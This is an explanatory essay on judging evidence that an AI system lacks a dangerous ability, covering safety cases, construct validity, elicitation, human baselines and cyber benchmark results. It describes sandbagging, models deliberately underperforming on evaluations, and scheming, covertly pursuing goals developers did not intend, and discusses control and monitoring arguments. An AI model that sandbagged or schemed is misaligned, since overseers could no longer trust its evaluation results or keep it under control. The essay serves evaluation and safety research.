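# Testing the evidence that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability: construct validity, benchmark performance and transfer

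## What an inability claim is and what the three tests ask

An inability claim is the claim that an AI system could not do a specified harmful thing even if nobody tried to stop it. Developers make such claims about, for example, breaking into computer networks or helping a novice build a biological weapon. The evidence is usually that the system did badly in evaluations, where the developer gave it tasks resembling parts of the harmful activity. How much a bad result proves depends on what the tasks measure, how dependable the low scores are, and whether the system people eventually use will have the same weakness.

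### Safety cases and the arguments inside them

An inability claim is usually one part of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Its objectives set how safe is safe enough. In their sketch, the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. Arguments then connect the objectives to evidence such as test results, and a statement of scope gives the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

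Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown only that they followed set rules for product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not lead companies to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. Nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving now use safety cases too, although Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work and that some critics think they create false assurance. The practice is still new in AI. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft.

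*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that a developer can put in a safety case, and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. In a control argument, he is able to steal the diamond but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he is free and able to steal it, but the claim is that he does not steal. In a deference argument, the diamond's owner relies on the head of a security firm, who says the diamond is safe.

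The infant cannot walk, so he will not take the diamond even from an open room. The other robbers might, because a jail can have a faulty lock and an honest person can change. Clymer and colleagues apply the infant's standard to AI systems, saying that an inability argument should still hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction on it.

In practice, inability claims and control claims can overlap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind presented this as an inability argument, but part of it assumes that staff will oversee the model about as closely as they oversee human employees, so the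 argument is at least partly about control.

### Why developers have relied on inability

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) regard inability as the simplest and best-understood argument for a system's safety, and observe that developers largely rely on it. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers implicitly use low benchmark scores to justify safety. This reasoning is appealing because a model that cannot pass a biology quiz seems unlikely to be much help with a bioweapon.

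There is a deeper attraction, which is that the developer does not have to prove that the model is well-intentioned. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show why with a simple decomposition of the risk from scheming:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

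Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that the system can scheme is 0.01. The product then cannot exceed 0.01, even if a system with the ability would certainly use it and succeed. The middle factor concerns the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues think that alignment science, the study of how to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, is too young to support a core safety argument. If either the first or the last factor is low, the middle one doesn't need to be estimated. A developer can defend a low last factor by arguing that even a scheming system would be too weak to do serious damage. Balesni and colleagues offer the formula as a way to organise the reasoning and warn that any numbers put into it would very likely be miscalibrated.

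The alternative still looks hard two years later. Westover (2026) writes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Developers therefore have a strong reason to prefer claims about what a model cannot do, while such claims remain believable.

Inability claims will not remain believable for every system and every risk. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to very capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in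 many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. For Astra's cybersecurity risk, the safety argument already has to rest on safeguards rather than inability.

In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, Britain's AI Security Institute expects that arguments for more capable systems will still include inability claims. For instance, a developer who relies on safeguards against human misuse must also argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

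### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

If a system breaks into a practice server once, it has the ability, at least under those conditions, and later failures do not change that. A system that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the instructions, lacked a necessary tool, run out of attempts, or been given a faulty task. It might even have performed below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

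Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system's success on a test sets a lower bound on what it can do, but failure sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen its best performance.

Elicitation is the effort to get that best performance. Evaluators improve the prompts, add tools, allow repeated attempts or train the model further on the task. Large gains can come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. A scaffold can improve performance without changing the model itself, just as a bookkeeper who muddles the accounts in her head may get them right with a calculator and a checklist.

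A benchmark score can greatly understate what a model can do with better supporting software, or scaffolding. When researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for discovering and exploiting security flaws, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a new scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart report that the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

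In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. A silent smoke alarm is evidence that the kitchen is not on fire, but a flat battery is a defeater because the alarm would be silent either way. Under-elicitation and sandbagging are defeaters for an inability claim because either could make a model do badly on a test even if it had the ability. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers write such defeaters into the safety case so that everyone can see how it might fail.

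Barnett and Thiergart think a model's failure on an evaluation shows very little on its own, and they do not believe that more thorough testing of the present kind will change that. Clymer and colleagues are more hopeful. They think failed evaluations can be strong evidence if the model still fails after the developer has trained it on demonstrations of the task, and if it falls short of the dangerous level by a wide margin of safety. A failure that persists through serious elicitation is stronger evidence than one that follows a single hasty prompt, though Barnett and Thiergart are right that no failure proves a ceiling on a model's ability.

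Their objection is strongest where good demonstrations do not exist. For example, evaluators can train a model on known kinds of security flaw, but they have no examples of kinds that no human has discovered. How well evaluators must draw out a model's abilities also depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, they need only do it better than the likely attackers. But a system acting on its own account might use abilities that no evaluator ever found.

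### Following one failed evaluation

A developer may want to show that its model could not help a technical novice find security flaws in a power grid's computers. Testing the model on a real grid would be too dangerous, so the developer uses proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful task and can be tested safely. Similarly, a driving examiner asks for an emergency stop on a quiet road to check whether the driver could stop if a child ran in front of the car.

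In the argument Goemans and colleagues describe, the developer then picks the easiest route to harm, reasoning that a system that fails there is unlikely to manage anything harder. Next, the developer assembles a suite of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. It may run the system on these automatically or measure uplift, which is how much better people do the task with the system than without it.

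In an invented example, the model, working alone, solves 2 of 40 exercises, while cybersecurity apprentices average 15. The developer can report that the model scored below the apprentice level on this suite, and then claims more broadly that the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution because it replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. The step is sound only if the exercises and test conditions represent the real activity. Finally, the developer extends the claim from the tested model to the product that customers will use, with whatever tools and memory they connect to it.

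Each link in this chain has its own test. The test of construct validity is whether the suite measures the ability in question. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, so testers must infer it from performance on tasks. Skill at finding vulnerabilities is a construct, and exercises that mostly reward familiarity with puzzle conventions would measure it badly. The test of benchmark performance is whether the results robustly show that the system performs poorly on the suite. A score of 2 out of 40 on a single run with a clumsy scaffold would not pass. The test of transfer is how far failure on the suite supports the claim that the deployed system lacks the ability. This test is harder to pass if customers can give the product tools that the evaluators left out. Strength at one link does not make up for weakness at another. For example, a flawless suite is of little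 use if nobody tried hard to get the model to succeed on it.

Barrett and colleagues set out the three tests together in April 2026, in their external review of the DeepMind safety case. They call construct validity "proxy validity". Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work, with limited contact with DeepMind. For each claim the evaluations were meant to support, they considered whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

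The concerns themselves are older. Psychologists have worried about construct validity since the 1950s because intelligence and anxiety, like hacking skill, are hard to observe directly. Statisticians have long studied how far a score on a limited number of trials can differ from the true rate, and safety engineers relate test results to the conditions in which the machine will operate. Within AI, Balesni and colleagues had already listed the assumptions that an inability argument needs, including that the tasks cover all the relevant abilities, that they are realistic enough to predict behaviour in deployment, and that elicitation brings out close to the best performance the system is capable of.

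### The narrow claim and the strong claim

When a system fails an evaluation, the result can support two different claims. The narrow claim is that the system does not reliably do the test tasks under the test conditions. The strong claim is that the system, as deployed, lacks the ability that would matter for harm. A release decision requires the strong claim, but test scores are direct evidence only for the narrow one.

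GPT-4 Turbo's first result on CyberSecEval 2, a success rate of 5%, was good evidence for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably exploit buffer overflows in the original set-up. Its later scores of 71% and 100% do not contradict that claim, but they show that the stronger claim, that the model lacked the ability, would have been wrong. Barrett and colleagues similarly judged that DeepMind's evidence gave moderate support to the narrow claims and only weak support to the strong ones.

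If the developer in the power-grid example ran its 40 exercises ten more times and the model kept failing, it would have stronger evidence for the narrow claim but little more for the strong one, because the extra runs would omit the same parts of the ability and use a scaffold with the same limitations. Support for the strong claim has to come from tasks that cover the missing parts of the ability, harder attempts at elicitation, or tests of the product with the tools and memory that its users will give it.

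## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The first step in judging an inability claim is to settle its wording before anyone looks at the scores. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking exercises. A developer who has already seen that result can set the danger threshold at 15, then raise it to 25 if the next model solves 17. Goemans and colleagues list a related defeater for their own argument, which is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on.

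A testable claim specifies the harm, the actor who would cause it, the ability the system would have to supply (and the level at which that ability becomes dangerous), the system itself, and the setting in which people will use it. "The model cannot help with serious cyberattacks" specifies none of these precisely. It could mean that a teenager could not use the model to shut down a hospital, or that the model would be useless to a foreign intelligence service, and those claims need different tests.

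### From the objective to the test

The 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues shows how a developer can fill in these details for cyberattacks. It starts with the objective that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They keep this objective qualitative because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level of risk. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable given the system's benefits.

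The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques defenders already know, and novel ones. A developer can list the most important conventional attacks and test for them, but cannot do this for attacks nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. The tests therefore support an inability claim only about conventional attacks, and the wording should include that limit.

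For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining a threat actor, a method of attack and a target. The actors range from a disgruntled worker with no technical skills to a state that can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. In the template's main example, the actor is someone without technical expertise, the method is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

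A technical non-expert might be a data analyst or an engineer who knows little about security. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in security. In the template, each has several weeks and a budget of up to $1,000, so they differ only in skill.

The developer tests the easiest risk models first, which assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI systems. It also assumes that the developer knows which attacks are easy, although governments keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce that problem.

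The template next sets out the proxy tasks, with one suite of capture-the-flag exercises for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. A discovery task might require the system to identify the file that contains a flaw and then the flawed lines of code. The hardest tasks involve new flaws that existing tools would miss. The test of construct validity examines whether such exercises measure the ability that matters.

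Finally, the developer chooses evaluation set-ups. As well as measuring uplift, the developer tests the system as an agent, on its own or with occasional help from a person. An attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent from the model and existing software, and it might accomplish more than the attacker could by asking the model questions.

### How people without the model set the threshold

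A score means little unless the developer knows how well people would do without AI help. In the template, evaluators estimate how technical non-experts and apprentices would each perform with only internet search. The apprentices' estimated score is the threshold.

In the power-grid example, apprentices averaged 15 out of 40. Suppose that non-experts with internet search average 5, and that similar people who also have the model average 9. The claim that the model gives attackers no help would be false, since scores nearly doubled, but the claim that it does not raise non-experts to apprentice level would still hold. A developer could loosely describe either claim as "no meaningful uplift".

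Even "apprentice level" needs a definition. If a quarter of the apprentices scored below 8, the average non-expert with the model outperforms some people who work in the field. A cautious developer might use the weakest quarter of apprentices as the threshold instead of the average apprentice. Either threshold is defensible if the developer chooses it before the test.

Experiments are the best way to measure these baselines, but volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation and face different practical constraints. The alternative is to ask experts how well each group would do.

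Another, more basic limitation of human baselines is that an AI system may use strategies that no human would, so a comparison with human skill may understate the risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which adapts DeepMind's safety case, includes this as an open defeater. It offers no alternative threshold and relies mainly on control measures instead. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of uplift covers skill but not volume. A model could stay below the threshold if it left every attacker a novice but let each of them attack a hundred targets instead of one.

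### Where leading models stand on cyber tasks

The template's example was a plausible claim in 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades cyber tasks by nearly the same levels of experience. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in AISI's tests of models released up to October 2025. In 2025, AISI tested the first model to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

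Progress then accelerated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

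The institute's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the count as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

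That is well within the $1,000 that the template allows a technical non-expert. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the models. But an inability claim has to hold without safeguards, so this is the right condition for judging one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that the model would break into a well-guarded company every time, but they do little to support the claim that it could not raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice.

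A developer can therefore no longer credibly make the template's example claim about the leading models. The method still applies to weaker models, and to other dangerous abilities if the developer can define actors and thresholds for them in the same way.

### Harm and setting left undefined

The claim in DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is incomplete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had left it to society to set the threshold.

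The reviewers needed a threshold to assess the claim, so they counted an incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. One of their sources, New York's RAISE Act, uses a lower threshold of 50 people killed or severely injured. An accident that killed 60 people would therefore be catastrophic under the Act, as the reviewers describe it, but its death toll would not make it severe under their own definition.

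The reviewers did not apply their definition consistently either. They cite a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 as a clear case of severe harm under ordinary human oversight, but that loss is well below their threshold of $1 billion. Their other main example, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, meets the threshold.

DeepMind also wrote that its argument applied to "internal deployment", but did not make clear whether this meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The difference matters because Google runs Android, Chrome and Search, and a model with access to their code could do far more damage than one confined to a research group. Barrett and colleagues wanted to know which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, and who would oversee them.

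The headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than the argument for it. The claim covered harm from a model that openly pursued the wrong goal, but the evidence concerned only harm through scheming. The abstract was more cautious, calling the models "almost certainly incapable". As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments that cover the other routes to harm. Narrowing is easier, but some other part of the safety case would then have to cover those routes.

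The thresholds that companies publish in their safety policies can be similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for cyberattacks, that the model "is effective at real-world cyberoffense operations", and criticises it for not including any probabilities. A model might meet that description by hacking one badly protected shop, or it might have to carry out a long campaign against a bank. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the main companies' wording, found that one company had no cyber threshold.

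### Where the system begins and ends

A developer must also say what it means by "the system". The term could mean the language model alone, the model with its scaffold and tools, or the whole arrangement of software and people around the model. The choice can change the result considerably. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best models with minimal scaffolding.

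DeepMind did not publish a description of the system it was making claims about, so Barrett and colleagues built their own, with eleven components in four layers:

| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | The person or team that sets the task; the reviewer who can approve or stop the work |
| Orchestration | The scaffold; the software that assembles prompts and background information; the memory |
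| Inference | The language model |
| Control and execution | Access rules; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logs; the process for responding to incidents |

In many of DeepMind's evaluation tasks, the model acted as an agent on a Linux computer, where it could read and change files. DeepMind's own account, that the evaluations tested only the language model, is therefore slightly overstated. But the tasks did not reproduce the prompts, memory or tools that staff would give the model at work.

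The missing components can supply an ability that the model lacks. DeepMind argued, in part, that the model had too little situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) to scheme successfully. A model that cannot work out where it is running may still learn this from its instructions or from notes it saved in an earlier session.

For an inability claim, the system boundary should include whatever adds to the system's ability and exclude whatever is there to restrain it. If the developer counts the safety monitors as part of the system, a harmless result may only show that the monitors worked, which is evidence for a control claim. Some components both restrain the system and add to its ability, such as a human reviewer who corrects the model's faulty code, making the system safer in some ways but also more capable.

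A developer can define an ability in a way that specifies the setup in which a model is judged. For example, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls a model cyber-capable if it can perform tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities when a scaffold lets it work as an agent. If a model fails at these tasks without a scaffold, that is not enough to show that it falls outside this definition.

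The boundary also depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers can reach it only through the developer's service, the developer can limit which tools they use with it and can withdraw it later. If anyone can download its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), users can retrain it and connect it to whatever they like. A claim that such a model lacks an ability has to allow for those changes.

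### A bad claim rewritten

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". The claim doesn't specify an actor, a level of harm or a setting, and no set of tests could cover every possible modification and use. The sample also cites training that makes the system refuse forbidden requests. Refusal is evidence about willingness rather than ability, since a system can refuse to do something it is able to do.

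For the power-grid example, a developer could write this instead:

> With its safeguards switched off, version 4.2 of the model cannot make technical non-experts as good as cybersecurity apprentices at using known methods to find and exploit flaws that would let an attacker cut power to 100,000 homes for a day. The model has web search, a tool for running code and a memory that lasts between sessions. The non-experts have $1,000 and three weeks. The claim covers customers who use the model through the company's own service and cannot change its weights.

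Before testing, the developer would add that apprentice level means an average of 15 out of 40 on the chosen exercises, which is what apprentices scored with only internet search. It would also commit to withdrawing the claim if non-experts using the model reached that average, or if the model reached it working alone as an agent.

The new version covers much less than the old one. It does not apply to experienced criminals, thieves who copy the weights, or kinds of attack nobody has seen before, and the developer needs a separate argument for each. But a reviewer can now say which test results would prove the claim wrong.

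## Test one: does the suite measure the ability?

Once the wording of a claim is settled, a reviewer can examine the tasks. A developer may call its suite a test of hacking skill when the scores depend mostly on how well a model follows instructions, or on a technique that an attacker doesn't need. In that case, the model could be dangerous even if it failed every task.

### From anxiety tests to AI benchmarks

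The term "construct validity" comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 to determine what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, write in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that testers have to investigate construct validity when they have no fully adequate measure of the attribute to check the test against and no agreed set of tasks that defines the attribute.

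"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an invented example in which scores on a new test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. Further studies then find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results support anxiety as the explanation and count against ambition.

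Cronbach and Meehl call the web of relationships around a construct a nomological network. AI evaluators mostly work without one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, consider such a network vital for judging claims about AI abilities and note that nobody has yet set one out. So an evaluator who wants to measure a model's skill at deceiving its overseers cannot look up which other skills should correlate with it.

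Salaudeen and colleagues also adopt Cronbach and Meehl's principle that researchers validate an inference from a test rather than the test itself. The narrow claim and the strong claim therefore need separate support.

### The parts of validity

To show what such an inference needs, Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

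Content validity is how fully an evaluation covers the relevant cases. Experts wrote GPQA's questions, which helps, but they may have left out important topics within its three subjects. A model that does badly on the topics they chose could be good at the ones they omitted.

Structural validity is the extent to which an evaluation reflects the internal structure of the construct. Inferring from GPQA that a model can reason about medical diagnoses requires showing that the questions draw on the same parts of reasoning as diagnosis. A single average can hide which parts a model is weak in, because two models with the same score may be weak in different ones.

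Convergent validity is how closely a test's scores agree with other measures of the same construct. If GPQA measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well when people test their reasoning in conversation. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such comparison in the evidence from GPQA's creators.

Discriminant validity is how well an evaluation separates the construct it is meant to measure from others that should be distinct. A high GPQA score might reflect scientific reasoning or a large store of memorised facts. The GPQA paper partly separates the two by also testing people who could search Google.

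Salaudeen and colleagues treat content validity as separate from construct validity. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* instead uses one broad standard, that the suite should reasonably represent the target ability. The broad standard is better for testing inability claims, because a gap in coverage can undermine such a claim as easily as a confusion between two skills. The test of transfer covers whether a result holds in other settings, which psychologists call external validity.

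Most writing on AI benchmarks is about claims that a model can do something, where the main risk is a score that is too high. If a model has seen the GPQA questions in training, its score will overstate its reasoning ability. That error is cautious when the claim is that a model lacks an ability, and failing questions it has already seen is stronger evidence of weakness than failing new ones. Inability claims are more threatened by errors that lower scores, and by gaps in the suite that would let a capable model do the dangerous task without the tested skill.

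### Why the proxy must be necessary

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, state that success at a proxy task must be necessary for success at the harmful task. If it is, a system that cannot do the proxy cannot do the harmful task either, though many systems might pass the proxy and still be harmless.

A person who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel. The pool is a good test of this, even though it is nothing like the Channel, because anyone who can swim the Channel can swim a length. But failing the pool test is weak evidence that the person cannot get to France, because they could take a ferry.

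A good proxy for an inability claim can therefore be quite easy. Developers often want realistic tasks, and realism helps show that a task is relevant, but each extra demand gives the model another way to fail. A model that cannot complete an elaborate simulated attack may have failed on a detail that the real attack would not involve. DeepMind acknowledged a version of this problem in its safety case, which lists as a defeater that its stealth tests might be too hard or too specific.

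A test can miss what Barnett and Thiergart call an unanticipated alternative path to harm. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can discover new flaws in the source code of power-grid software, and the model always fails. An attacker does not need to discover a new flaw, because he can look up a published one that the electricity company has not yet fixed. A model that helps him do that is dangerous even if its score for discovery is zero.

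In practice, few proxies are strictly necessary for the ability, so the strength of the evidence from a failure depends on how often a capable model would fail. Suppose 100 different models could all carry out the attack. If only 5 of them would fail the developer's suite, a failure is good evidence against the ability. It is much weaker evidence if 40 would fail because they rely on published flaws.

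Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the necessity condition for human misuse, provided the evaluators understand the methods of attack as well as the attackers do. They do not see how to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that does not require the tested skill. This distinction was clearer in 2024 than it is now. A person who sets a capable agent to work on a target benefits from any route the agent finds, even one they do not understand, so the same difficulty now affects some kinds of misuse.

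The necessity condition does reduce how much a suite has to test. Most serious harms require several steps, and a system that cannot do one of them will fail, however good it is at the others. Evaluators would have to test every step to show that a model can carry out an attack, but to show that it cannot, they only need to find at least one step on each route to the harm that the model cannot do and that neither its user nor its tools could do for it. A suite can therefore leave out many components of an ability as long as it covers every route.

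### Difficulty that has nothing to do with the ability

In the power-grid example, the model solved 2 of 40 exercises, compared with an average of 15 for apprentices. Suppose the scoring program accepts an answer only if it is a correctly formatted data record containing the file name, line number and type of flaw. If the model finds the flaw in 20 exercises but formats only 2 of those answers correctly, it scores 2 even though it found more flaws than the average apprentice. The low score would reassure the developer, but it would mostly measure how well the model formats its answers.

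Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test to catch this kind of mistake. If many students misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than weak mathematics. A researcher used this method to find that a Navy aptitude test required two different abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. AI evaluators can do something similar by reading the records of a model's attempts and sorting the failures by cause.

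In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% require answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for models. They advise evaluators to test formatting separately and to let the model try again after a badly formatted answer. If a benchmark requires background knowledge it is not meant to measure, evaluators should test that knowledge first and adjust the scores.

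Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as their worked example. The benchmark is supposed to measure reasoning, but a model can reason correctly and then get the multiplication wrong. GSM8K's creators noticed this and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues propose fixing the benchmark itself by letting the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program then evaluates. Otherwise, two laboratories could get different scores for the same model because only one supplied a calculator.

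Clumsy tools have the same effect as strict formats but are harder to spot, because agents depend on tools for almost everything. In DeepMind's tests of situational awareness, for example, a model could have failed because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. Both weaknesses are real, but a better scaffold could remove them.

### How often benchmark creators check

The review by Bean and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that other researchers have already examined published benchmarks, as a developer who prefers them may assume. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and examined the final 445.

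Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

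The reviewers also found that in 12.3% of cases, the creators relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME would therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers. Capture-the-flag exercises have a similar problem. Their designers want puzzles that are fun and that contestants can solve in an afternoon, qualities that have little to do with attacks on a power grid.

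These figures are approximate. One main reviewer assessed each paper, and when second reviewers independently assessed 46 of them, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, as many tests for dangerous abilities are. It cannot show that the suite in a particular safety case is bad, but it does show that a developer who borrows a benchmark from a leading conference still has to check it.

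Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning". A suite can therefore have construct validity for a modest claim but lack it for a more ambitious one.

### What correlations between models can show

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that testers could often put an exact number on validity, but they showed how to set limits on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, squaring that correlation gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for the share that reflects creativity.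 That share would then be between 36% and 84%.

Latent factor models extend this reasoning to many tests at once. The basic model is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one system's scores on a set of tasks, and f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, which nobody observes directly. L is a table of loadings, which express how strongly each task depends on each ability. The error term, e, covers everything else that affected the scores, such as a confusingly worded question. A statistical program estimates the loadings from the scores of many systems.

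The loadings give convergent and discriminant validity a precise meaning. For convergent validity, two hacking suites should both have positive loadings on hacking skill, say 0.8 and 0.7. For discriminant validity, a history quiz should have a lower loading than either suite, say 0.1. If the quiz had a loading of 0.75, the supposed hacking skill would probably be something more general.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks, which included logic puzzles, counting objects and detecting sarcasm. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor, which looked like a general ability, was largely a stand-in for the model's size, measured by its number of parameters. Size alone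 accounted for about 47% of the variation in the factor.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. Each ability becomes

f = w log n + ε

where n is the number of parameters, w expresses how strongly the ability grows with size, and ε is whatever size does not explain. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for the fact that small models do no better than guessing and large ones level off near full marks. The dominant factor then gave way to three substantial ones, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting, the second on tasks that need some feel for meaning, and the third on tasks that require a model to keep track of several steps.

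Kearns credits much of the improvement to separating size from ability, but his own results cast some doubt on this. When he transformed the scores and left size out, he got nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to be the main reason the dominant factor broke up. His model predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a rival method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average difference was not statistically significant. He says that the study was exploratory and cannot establish causes, and that none of the tasks concerned safety.

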